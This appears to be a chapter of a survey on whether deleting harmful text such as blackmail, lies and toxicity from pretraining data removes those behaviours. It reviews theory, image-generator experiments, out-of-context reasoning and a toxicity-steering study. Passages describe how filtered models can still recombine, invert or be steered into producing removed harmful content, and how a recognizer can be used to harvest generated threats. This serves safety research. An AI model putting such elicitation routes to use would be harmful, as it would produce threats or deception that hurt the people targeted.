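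A propensity does not involve guessing missing quantities. Kalai and colleagues note that models avoid spelling mistakes because correct spellings form a learnable pattern. A kind of text removed from the training data should likewise become very improbable if it breaks a pattern that all the remaining text follows. Blackmail breaks few such patterns, because it follows the usual conventions of grammar and letter writing, and many lawful letters also ask for money by a certain date.

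### Staying valid at the cost of breadth

Generalizing beyond the data need not produce anything forbidden. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proves this in a setting where a language is any infinite set of strings and the learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner must reach a point after which everything it outputs is new and belongs to the chosen language. The paper gives an algorithm that succeeds for every such list.

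The result is surprising because the related task of naming the true language is impossible for most interesting lists, as Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed decades ago. If one candidate language contains letters of every kind and another contains all letters except blackmail, both still fit after any number of harmless letters, so the learner can't be sure that blackmail is forbidden. It can still be safe by writing only harmless letters, which belong to both languages.

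Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids invalid strings by moving to smaller and smaller candidates, so it may end up generating from a narrow part of the true language. They asked whether some algorithm could avoid this narrowing. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) showed that for most lists none can, at least among generators that write one token at a time, as language models do. The paper says a generator has *breadth* if it can eventually produce every unseen string of the true language. Whenever naming the language is impossible, a generator with breadth must remain able to produce some strings outside it. This holds even if the generator is allowed to miss finitely many valid strings, provided that the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing.

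They also connect the two goals to the two directions of the KL divergence. Breadth corresponds to a finite KL(p′‖q), and staying inside the language corresponds to a finite KL(q‖p′). Pretraining minimizes KL(p′‖q), so it pushes a model toward breadth and penalizes invalid output only indirectly, because any probability given to that output is taken from valid text.

This trade-off applies to deleted behavior, but it only concerns which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them. A broad generator can't be certain to exclude everything outside the filtered data, though the strings it fails to exclude need not be harmful. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds a less severe trade-off for learners that know which strings matter more. By introducing preferred strings carefully over time, such a learner can guarantee meaningful breadth while keeping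 hallucinations rare, although it cannot eliminate them.

Kalavasis and colleagues found that a learner can achieve both breadth and validity for every countable list of languages if it also sees strings outside the target language, labeled as such. A filter removes this kind of example. Deleting the blackmail letters removes text a learner could imitate, but also the clearest evidence of which strings fall outside the language.

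*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) comes closest to modeling the problem directly. It defines a language K of text to imitate and a language H of harmful text, which can overlap. The learner sees labeled strings from both and must generate strings from K without ever producing one from H. The paper proves that this is at least as hard as identifying an unknown language, so no algorithm can do it in general.

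The labeled harmful examples don't help here for two reasons. They don't cover everything outside the safe language, whereas the negative examples of Kalavasis and colleagues eventually do. And the learner can't be sure that a string from K is safe when it arrives, because the string may later turn out to be in H as well. A learner with an imperfect filter is in much the same position, since any document it keeps might be one the filter missed.

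A perfect filter would remove that difficulty, because the learner would see only strings from K that are not in H. If there are infinitely many of these, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem applies again. The learner could not do this filtering for itself. But the theory assumes that someone can decide which strings belong to H.

### Where the leaked probability goes

The bounds so far concern the total probability outside the support and give little information about where that probability is concentrated. Research on image generators provides some evidence about this. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) defines a hallucination as a sample from a region where the real data have zero or negligible probability, and examines where such samples fall.

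Often they fall between clusters of real data. If x and y are typical examples from two neighboring clusters, the model also generates points of the form

θx + (1 − θ)y, with θ between 0 and 1

even when no real example lies there. The researchers drew 100 million samples for each of their histograms in a test where the data were single numbers from a few separate bell curves. The trained model filled in some of the gaps between them. It did this mainly for clusters that were close together.

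If a developer deleted a cluster of training data but kept the clusters on both sides of it, the trained model would tend to give some probability to text like the deleted data. This effect should weaken as the gap widens, so deleting a whole region should work better than deleting a thin slice of it.

The result of the bell-curve experiment applies more directly to recorded actions than to text. If one driver passed a tree on the left and another passed it on the right, the angle halfway between their steering angles is also a possible steering angle, and it may point at the tree. Two letters have no halfway point in the same sense. A language model can still combine concepts that it learned separately, but the experiment provides no evidence of how often this happens.

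## Deception, manipulation and cruelty in ordinary text

In the letters archive, a victim, a solicitor and a novelist had also written about blackmail, so it remained in the data after the blackmailers' threats were removed. Most depictions of deception and cruelty in real text also come from people who do nothing wrong by writing them.

### The people who write about wrongdoing

In *Othello*, Iago convinces a general that his wife is unfaithful, largely by seeming reluctant to discuss it. Shakespeare invented Iago, so there is no manipulator whose writing a developer could delete. *Dangerous Liaisons*, a French novel from 1782, consists entirely of letters, many of which show two aristocrats plotting to ruin other people. Manipulation is the plot of both works, so a filter could remove it only by deleting them whole.

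Historians often describe other people's cruelty. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the bodies and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Its writer was documenting the cruelty of the mob and of the people who bought the postcards. Filtering out pages that describe cruelty would also remove the historical record of it, so Maini and colleagues rewrote pages like this instead of discarding them.

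A journalist who reports a threat usually quotes it. The threat is the conduct of the person quoted, so a filter could cut only the quotation, but readers would then not know what the threat was. Court records are harder to filter, because a judge who convicts a swindler has to set out what the swindler told his victims, in what order, and why they believed him. Without those findings, the judgment would not describe the crime. A model may well learn more about fraud from the judgment than from the swindler's own letters, because the judgment includes what he hid from his victims.

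Readers write to advice columns about a husband who hides his debts or a mother who plays her children off against each other, and sometimes about what they have done themselves. The columnist explains how the deception or manipulation works. A filter would have to delete the reader's letter, and the reply makes little sense without it. Banks and police forces publish fraud warnings that describe what criminals do and often include a sample message. If a filter removed the description and the sample, the public would not know what kind of fraud to look for.

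Even moral instruction needs a wrongdoer. In one of Aesop's fables, a fox flatters a crow into singing so that she drops her cheese. The fable teaches children to distrust flattery by showing the fox's motive, his lie and its success in a few lines, so removing the fox would also remove the lesson.

Negotiators and advertisers are different because they may practice deception or manipulation themselves. A buyer who would pay $300 writes that he can pay at most $250. A shop advertises online that its sale ends tonight, though it said the same thing last night. Few people would call either author a bad demonstrator, but a filter would have to delete a lot of ordinary business correspondence and advertising to remove bluffing and false urgency.

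### How much of it there is

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classified web pages using a distinction close to the one between doing harm and describing it. They sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the pages into three groups. "Toxic" pages promote or carry out harm, such as a detailed guide to financial fraud. "Topical" pages discuss harm without promoting it, such as an encyclopedia's history of American riots. "Safe" pages do neither.

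| | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

In Common Crawl, toxic pages slightly outnumber topical ones, mainly because of pornography. In C4 and FineWeb, which are filtered, topical pages are about three times as common as toxic ones. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to C4 and FineWeb having proportionally more news, law and health pages, and fewer shopping sites, than Common Crawl. For hate and violence, FineWeb has roughly twelve topical pages for every toxic one. If a developer deleted every toxic page from FineWeb and nothing else, about one in nine of the remaining pages would still discuss harm.

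The classifier makes many of its mistakes on journalism. On 491 pages labeled by two experts, Mendu and colleagues found that GPT-4o caught 79% of the toxic pages overall, but only 61% in the hate and violence category. They attribute its weaker performance there to pages that report one party's hateful statement about another. They also trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, to filter pages in bulk. On its own test set, it caught 44% of the toxic pages in that category, and most of its false alarms were also news reports of this kind. Filtering with HarmFormer would therefore remove some news reports about hatred and leave some hateful pages in the data.

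Maini and colleagues scored text from 0 (safe for any audience) to 5 (highly unsafe), and most of their web text scored 0. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues later ran that project's classifier on a corpus of 500 billion tokens for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). Documents scoring 3 or more contained 5.5% of the tokens.

That figure probably overstates the amount of the kind of harmful text the classifier was built to find. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe (a score of 5). It rated 2.7% severe and 61% benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and lists of web address owners. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it can't be used to estimate how much harmful text scored below 3.

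In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) looked for toxic text in GPT-2's training corpus and in an open imitation of that corpus. Both were built from links that people had posted on Reddit. They counted a document as toxic if Perspective, an automated toxicity detector, scored it at 0.5 or higher. They found that 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's corpus were toxic, compared with 2.1% in the imitation.

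Tracing the links in the imitation of GPT-2's training corpus showed that at least 3% of its documents came from Reddit communities that the site had since banned or restricted. These documents were more toxic than the rest, as were articles from unreliable news sites, so deleting these sources would have removed a disproportionate amount of toxic text. But OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive communities when it built GPT-2's corpus, which still had twice the toxicity of the imitation. The two corpora covered different periods, so this comparison doesn't show that the exclusions failed, but it does show that a corpus can remain fairly toxic after its makers have blocked the obvious sources.

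### What the classifiers count

Perspective defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion, whereas a con artist needs his victim to stay. Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective also relies on swear words and slurs, much as a word list does. It detected 51% of the pages that Mendu and colleagues' experts had labeled toxic.

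Maini and colleagues used a broader scale that covers profanity, insults, sexual content, violence, crime, extremist beliefs and careless advice, but it has no criterion for lying or manipulation. A page containing "damn" can score 1, while a letter in which a son talks his mother out of seeing her friends by hinting that they laugh at her would probably score 0.

Maini and colleagues also propose a report card for training data that counts how often certain phrases occur. The phrases for non-violent crime include "blackmail attempt" and "extortion scheme", those for defamation include "defamation lawsuit", and those for self-harm include "suicide hotline". A court reporter has more reason than a blackmailer to write "blackmail attempt", so these counts may reflect how much a corpus discusses wrongdoing more than how many wrongdoers contributed to it.

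Mendu and colleagues sort harm into hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual harm, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm. Deception has no category of its own, but it appears in the form of disinformation and guides to fraud. Open advice to deceive can still count as toxic. In one passage they labeled toxic, the writer advises sending a man a picture of a faked pregnancy test and copying in his girlfriend. If the message to the man appeared alone on a page, it would read as a short note sharing some news.

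A developer could set the threshold low enough to delete most depictions of crime and violence too. On Maini and colleagues' scale, a text that scores 0 contains no violence and no reference to illegal activity, so keeping only those texts would remove most crime reporting and much historical writing. Even this strict standard would probably leave the son's letter in the data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found that base models trained only on text scored as safe were the least safe in their comparison under standard sampling.

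### Prolific liars and everybody else

Deleting the worst liars from a dataset would reduce the amount of lying in it but not eliminate it. Psychologists have estimated how lies are distributed across a population, so we can estimate how large the reduction would be.

In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. About 60% said none, and almost half of the reported lies came from 5% of the people.

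Suppose these 1,000 people were the demonstrators, and a developer deleted everything said by the 50 who lied most. The number of lies would fall by almost half. But about 400 people had told at least one lie, and about 350 of them would still be in the data, so about 37% of the remaining demonstrators would have lied that day.

Excluding people who lie becomes harder as the record of their behavior gets longer. DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), in *Lying in Everyday Life*, had 77 college students and 70 other people keep diaries of their lies for a week. The students averaged about two lies a day and the others about one. Only seven of the 147 reported no lies. A developer who wanted data only from people who hadn't lied that week would have to discard 95% of these demonstrators, and would have only self-reports as evidence that the other seven hadn't lied.

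Halving the number of lies in the training data should make a model lie less by default, but in the letters example, less than one suggestive sentence in the prompt would offset that reduction.

These studies rely on self-reports and mostly concern conversation, not writing. The lies were also mostly small. DePaulo and colleagues' participants said they hadn't planned their lies much and didn't consider them serious. Far fewer people must account for blackmail, since most people never blackmail anyone. Removing blackmailers' writing from the data would therefore remove nearly all real blackmail messages. Most of what a model could learn about blackmail would then come from the novels, judgments and warnings.

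### Predicting people who have something to hide

Text that contains a threat or a lie also carries evidence of its writer's beliefs and goals. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model trained to predict text can infer these beliefs and goals, and that the inferences can shape what the model writes next. The paper acknowledges that the models of the time did this unreliably.

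A writer's beliefs and goals affect which words come next, so a model that can estimate them from the text so far will predict better. Minder and colleagues apply the same reasoning to personas. They write that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict.

In symbols, let z stand for what a speaker believes and wants, and s for the text so far. Then

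p(next words | s) = Σ p(next words | s, z) p(z | s), summed over every z

This has the same form as the mixture of correspondents in the letters archive, but with beliefs and aims instead of sources. Predicting a deceiver well requires tracking what he knows and what the other person believes, as in the story of David and Linda.

Suppose a story mentions that a car's gearbox is failing, and the owner then tries to sell the car. The buyer asks whether it has given any trouble, and in 80% of such stories the seller says it hasn't. A model that doesn't take motives into account might assign equal probability to the two answers, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that assigns the lie a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50. Training therefore favors the second model by an average of about 0.19 nats per scene, even if every author in the data is honest and the seller ends up in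 court in every story.

Andreas's argument doesn't prove that a model must represent false beliefs and hidden motives. A model could learn that sellers in stories usually say their cars run beautifully, without representing what anyone knows. This shortcut would work for many stories about used cars, but it would fail when the seller is honest or has been fooled about the gearbox. The more varied the stories, the more a model gains from working out who knows what. How well any particular model does this is an empirical question that low loss alone can't settle.

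If the argument is right, removing deceivers from the data does not remove the pressure to understand deception. Removing that pressure would mean deleting the honest seller's story as well, because predicting what he does also depends on knowing that he could have lied.

### Knowing how a liar talks

Even a very good model of liars need not lie much. Novelists who write convincing swindlers are not usually swindlers, and a fraud investigator has to be able to guess what the fraudster will say next. The same formula shows why this could be true of a language model:

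p(lie | s) = Σ p(lie | s, z) p(z | s)

The first factor is how a speaker of a given kind would behave, and the second is how likely it is that such a speaker is talking. Suppose the model predicts that a liar would answer falsely 80% of the time and anyone else 1% of the time. If the text so far suggests a one-in-a-thousand chance that the speaker is a liar, the model answers falsely about 1.1% of the time, and almost all of that comes from the 1% rate for other speakers. If the text suggests a 90% chance, the model answers falsely 72% of the time.

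Removing liars from the training data lowers the probability a model assigns to the speaker being a liar in ordinary contexts. But novels and court judgments still contain examples of how liars speak, so a prompt that clearly points to a liar can still produce a convincing lie.

Mendu and colleagues ran a related test, although it covered their five kinds of harm and not lying. They cut short more than 10,000 passages from web pages and had six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families continue them. When the opening was toxic, the continuation was toxic 76% of the time. The rate was only slightly higher for openings that discussed harm without promoting it (12%) than for safe openings (10%).

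This fits the idea that a model distinguishes a speaker who describes harm from one who intends it. However, the 76% figure is inflated because the researchers judged toxic openings together with their continuations, so a harmless continuation could still count as toxic. They also chose where to cut each passage to maximize the risk of a toxic continuation, so none of the three rates describes ordinary use.

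Gehman and colleagues noticed a related pattern in GPT-3 and other models of its time, in which some prompts led every model they tested to produce highly toxic text. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but some of the innocuous ones contained an opening quotation mark. A quotation mark signals that someone else is about to speak, and a model trained on a lot of journalism may predict something outrageous because people get quoted for saying such things.

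Later training could also turn a model of liars into a tendency to lie. Minder and colleagues raise the concern, as a hypothesis, that fine-tuning assembles an assistant from fragments of many speakers in the pretraining data, and that the assistant inherits the values expressed in them. If so, honest authors matter too, since some fragments would come from a judge explaining a fraud rather than the man who committed it.

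We could use the used car example to test for lying by having the model write the seller's reply and then asking it, outside the story, whether the gearbox was sound. A model that writes the lie and then answers correctly has imitated a liar without deceiving anyone. If it answers that the gearbox was fine, it may have carried the lie over into its own answer, or it may have failed to follow the story. We would need more questions to tell which.

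## How models combine harmless pieces into behavior that was removed

Suppose the filter also deletes every novel, judgment and fraud warning that contains a blackmail letter, so nothing in the archive depicts blackmail. The remaining letters still contain its parts. People confide secrets to friends, and shopkeepers ask customers to pay what they owe. A model trained on both kinds of letter might be able to combine these parts into blackmail. Researchers call this compositional generalization, in which a model learns two attributes separately and produces a combination of them that it never saw.

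### One empty cell out of four

We can sort the letters by whether the writer mentions a secret and whether the writer demands money.

| | No demand | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| No secret | Holiday news | Unpaid bills |
| Secret | Confidences | Blackmail (deleted) |

What the model can do with the empty cell depends on how it represents the other three. If it stores each kind of letter as a separate item, it has nothing to use for the fourth. But it might represent a letter as the sum of two vectors (lists of numbers), one for each attribute:

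u(secret, demand) = a(secret) + b(demand)

The three remaining cells then determine the fourth:

u(yes, yes) = u(yes, no) + u(no, yes) − u(no, no)

The two attributes never occur together in the filtered archive, so the model should rarely combine them by default. But training doesn't constrain what it writes after an opening that calls for both.

A blackmail letter also needs a threat to reveal the secret unless the money is paid. Lawful letters make conditional threats too, as when a landlord threatens to go to court unless the rent arrives by Friday. Applying that conditional structure to someone's secret is probably harder than adding two attributes, and most of the experiments below test only the easier kind of combination.

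Models don't always learn additive representations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers on some combinations of attributes and tested them on the rest. More images of the same combinations didn't help, but a greater variety of combinations did, and only high variety produced the additive structure. They proved that once a model has this structure, seeing each attribute value in two combinations is enough for it to recognize all the other combinations. Large pretrained models did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect.

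These tests covered only recognition, so the result may not hold for generation. If it does, the variety that makes a training set useful also makes it easier for a model to rebuild a deleted combination. Combinations are often missing even when nobody has deleted them. Uselis and colleagues found that most noun-adjective pairings never occur in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images.

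### Held-out combinations in image models

Simple drawings let researchers control which combinations a model is trained on. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data contained four of the eight combinations. After about 20 passes through the data, the model could draw combinations that differed from a training example in one attribute. After about 40, it could also draw the one remaining combination, which differed in two.

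Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, tested the four-cell case. They trained a model on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 of each, and then prompted it for small blue ones. At first the model generated images close to one of the three kinds in its training data. After about 8,000 training steps, some runs generated small blue circles almost every time, while others never reached that rate. But when the researchers exaggerated the color in the input, or added the model's internal representation of "blue" directly, every run generated small blue circles from about 6,000 steps on.

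The model could therefore produce the missing combination before ordinary prompts elicited it. This gap was larger with photographs of celebrities. After two million steps, a model trained without images of women in hats still didn't produce one when prompted, but the researchers could make it do so by changing its internal activity. A few failed prompts are therefore weak evidence that a model can't produce a combination deleted from its training data.

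Models fail to recombine attributes that the training data don't separate. In one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, the only small objects were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning on some of the missing combinations didn't fix this. Park and colleagues masked the word "red" in the labels of red triangles and then asked the model for a blue triangle. As they masked the word in more labels, the drawings went from blue to purple to red.

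How often an attribute appears also matters. Okawa and colleagues found that their model learned to change color after about ten examples of one combination, but needed more to learn to change shape. They suggest that a filter doesn't have to be perfect if it keeps the number of examples of a concept below such a threshold. This could work for a rare component, but secrets and demands for money are both common in ordinary letters.

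### Removing a concept from an image generator

In 2022 OpenAI released DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on data from which it had removed violent and sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers on a few hundred labeled examples per category, then had people label more images that were likely to expose the classifiers' mistakes. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, reasoning that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed broke no rule.

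OpenAI tested the filters by training one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit material when prompted for it. It also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered copy drew some women. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

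OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had made scarce. An image four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data got four times the weight. This reduced both changes in word frequency to about 1%. For the next model, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones, which recovered training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

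OpenAI's GLIDE comparison didn't measure how much unsafe output came from recombination. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, came closer by training the same image generator repeatedly with different shares of unsafe images in the data. They tested it with 9,000 adversarial prompts, written to elicit unsafe images, and 1,000 safe ones. When 9.6% of training images were unsafe, 26.4% of outputs were unsafe. This fell to 20.6% at 1.2%, the original share in their collection, and to 16.6% with no unsafe training images. Safe prompts produced about 1% unsafe images regardless of the share in the training data.

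Images that the filter missed seem too rare to explain this. When Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the generator probably composes unsafe images from safe ones. They reached this conclusion by elimination, and the text encoder, a separate model that processes the prompt, accounts for some of the remaining unsafe outputs. Replacing it with an encoder trained for safety reduced unsafe outputs from 16.6% to 9.6%. Fine-tuning the original filtered generator on attractive, entirely safe pictures raised them to 25.3%, perhaps because the generator became better at drawing in general.

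Filtering had the largest effect on nudity and sexual content, and hardly any on hate and self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs to have seen nudity to draw it, whereas humiliation depends on how ordinary figures are arranged. If so, a model can assemble hateful images more easily than nude ones from the material that remains after filtering.

Deleting a component works better than deleting a combination. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes a case in which developers removed every image of a person from the training data and then could not find a prompt that made the model draw people. But a generator that can't draw people is far less useful than any commercial one. *Pristine Models* (2026) points out that even narrower removals have a drawback, because the model could also have learned things unrelated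 to the unwanted concept from the discarded images.

### Facts that no document states

Some of the cleanest tests in language remove a grammatical construction from the training data. In experiments reported in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), small models trained without a construction still handled it nearly as well as models that had seen it. Some of that ability may have come from examples the filters missed rather than from related constructions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examined the training sentences that influenced such models and found that some contained the removed construction. The filter for agreement between determiners and nouns, for example, had let through "those products" because "products" wasn't on its word list. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises the same possibility, and recounts an experiment with invented words in which models learned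 from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

Facts can also be spread over many documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, wanted to know whether a model could infer a fact after a censor had removed every statement of it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now old, on documents that each gave one small clue. They then asked about the hidden fact without showing the clues again or letting the model reason in writing. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

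| Task | Training documents | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from a code-named city to others at least 2,000 km away | Which city it is | Named it 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | The coin's bias | In 22 of 24 models, the answers showed whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs | A rule such as x + 14 | Wrote correct definitions for most of the simple rules |
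| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed rules | Which two rules | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden values are odd or even | Each value, 0 or 1 | Gave the right value 80% probability on average |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and Treutlein and colleagues repeated the parity result with Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Combining inferred facts was much harder. When GPT-3.5 had to apply one hidden function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

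Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable because results varied between runs and with the wording of the question, especially for complicated hidden facts. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage it where safety was at stake. Their datasets also contained little besides clues, whereas in pretraining the clues would be scattered among irrelevant documents. The cities task is also limited as a model of censorship, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to work out that a code name referred to it, while a censored fact is one the model hasn't learned.

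Later work has found both extensions and limits of this ability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training data to explain behavior they see in later data. Models can also describe tendencies that their training never named. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites models that called themselves risky after training on risky choices. Similarly, a few examples can suggest a whole persona. However, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models generalize better on average from documents in the prompt than from fine-tuning on them. Treutlein and colleagues had found the opposite, but on tasks they chose to show what fine-tuning could do. A censored model may therefore miss a connection between its training documents that it would make if they were in its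 prompt.

### Turning a description around

Developers train models to recognize harmful text, condemn it and refuse to write it. This training teaches models a description of the harmful behavior, and using that description to produce the behavior is called inversion. For example, the refusal "I won't write a letter that threatens to reveal a man's affair unless he pays" contains a fair summary of how to write that letter.

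For recognition, Bayes' rule shows how the reversal works:

p(x | harmful) = p(harmful | x) p(x) / p(harmful)

A recognizer estimates p(harmful | x), and an ordinary language model samples from p(x), so a person with both could generate many letters and keep the ones the recognizer flags. Suppose one letter in 10,000 is a threat, and the recognizer flags 90% of threats and 0.1% of harmless letters. Out of 10,000 letters, it flags about eleven, and about one of those is a threat. If a better prompt makes one letter in 100 a threat, about 90% of the flagged letters are threats. This filtering can only find threats that the language model sometimes writes.

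A model can sometimes carry out a behavior from its description alone, as when the model in the Pangolin experiment answered in German. Treutlein and colleagues' models could also invert simple functions, giving the input for a stated output after training only in the other direction. Earlier studies, however, had found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer questions that start from B. Treutlein and colleagues suspect their models succeeded because they could already invert simple functions before this training.

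A model can turn its ability to recognize a harmful behavior into the ability to produce it only if it already has the skills and knowledge the behavior requires. Similarly, most people can hear that a piano is out of tune without being able to tune it. A model that can already write a firm letter about money needs little more than a description of blackmail to write it. Recognizing a dangerous recipe, however, doesn't give a model the quantities.

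### Where recombination stops

Every component has to be right at once, so the chance of success falls as components multiply. In Okawa and colleagues' simple mathematical model, each of n components has a probability p of being learned at each training step. After t steps, the probability that the model has learned all of them is

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

A trained model's chance of completing a procedure also falls as the number of steps, n, grows. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes three steps 86% of the time and fifty steps 8% of the time. Blackmail takes few steps, and a clumsy threat can still frighten its reader, whereas a long technical procedure may fail because of one wrong step.

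New rules are also harder than new combinations. *MatheMagic* (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to infer altered mathematical rules from examples, leaving out one rule each time. The model inferred the missing rule only when that rule was exceptionally simple. Although it had trained on every other rule in the set, it hadn't learned a general method for inferring new ones. A larger model might do better.

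Research on recombination usually assumes that the model already knows the components, and *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that its own tests do too. This assumption is safe for blackmail, but a model may not know the exact quantities in the chemist's deleted letters.

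## What removing toxic text does to a model's behavior

Insults and threats require no rare facts, so a model can still learn most of what they teach from the text that remains after a filter deletes them. Several teams have nonetheless measured the effects of such filters. Most of their experiments concern toxicity, meaning insults, slurs and other abuse, which automated detectors can score easily.

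In 2020, Gehman and colleagues found that training GPT-2 further on text with little toxicity reduced its toxic output more than banning offensive words did, although no method they tried was completely reliable. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) later reported that developers who filter out toxic text may have to choose between a model that writes less of it and one that is better at recognizing it. Fine-tuning reduced such effects of data selection but did not eliminate them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same filtering also hurt question answering in most subject areas.

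Removing toxic text from the training data can weaken a model's ability to recognize toxicity. Developers rarely release a base model as it is, and the later steps that make it polite may depend on that ability.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues tested this by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. Every version trained on the same amount of clean C4 text, so adding 4chan posts also increased the total, from 20.1 billion tokens to as many as 25.7 billion. The team trained a model on each mixture twice, from different random starting points.

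The model trained without 4chan still had some abusive text in its training data. Mendu and colleagues classed about 2% of C4's pages as toxic, although Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost free of toxicity.

More 4chan text made the models better at answering whether a statement was toxic. Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal activity had changed. They trained a probe on each of a model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Each probe was a simple classifier that used the head's activity to predict whether human raters had called a statement toxic. With 25% 4chan text, the average probe was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than with none. But more heads had very accurate probes, and a developer would want to adjust those heads.

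The researchers tried an adjustment called steering. While the model writes, steering shifts the activity of 30 heads away from the direction that the probes associate with toxicity. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful and two common kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two answers.

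The Perspective detector scored the resulting text from 0 to 100. Half of the 6,000 test prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and half from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model's general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
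|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
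| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before any treatment, the model trained without 4chan data was less toxic. After every treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic. The gap was large for steering and DPO but under three points for supervised fine-tuning.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the advantage of the model trained with 4chan data, because strong steering also damaged it more. It is fairer to compare them at similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model left almost the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is clearer with weak steering, which gave it lower toxicity on both sets and lower loss than the clean model had with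 medium steering.

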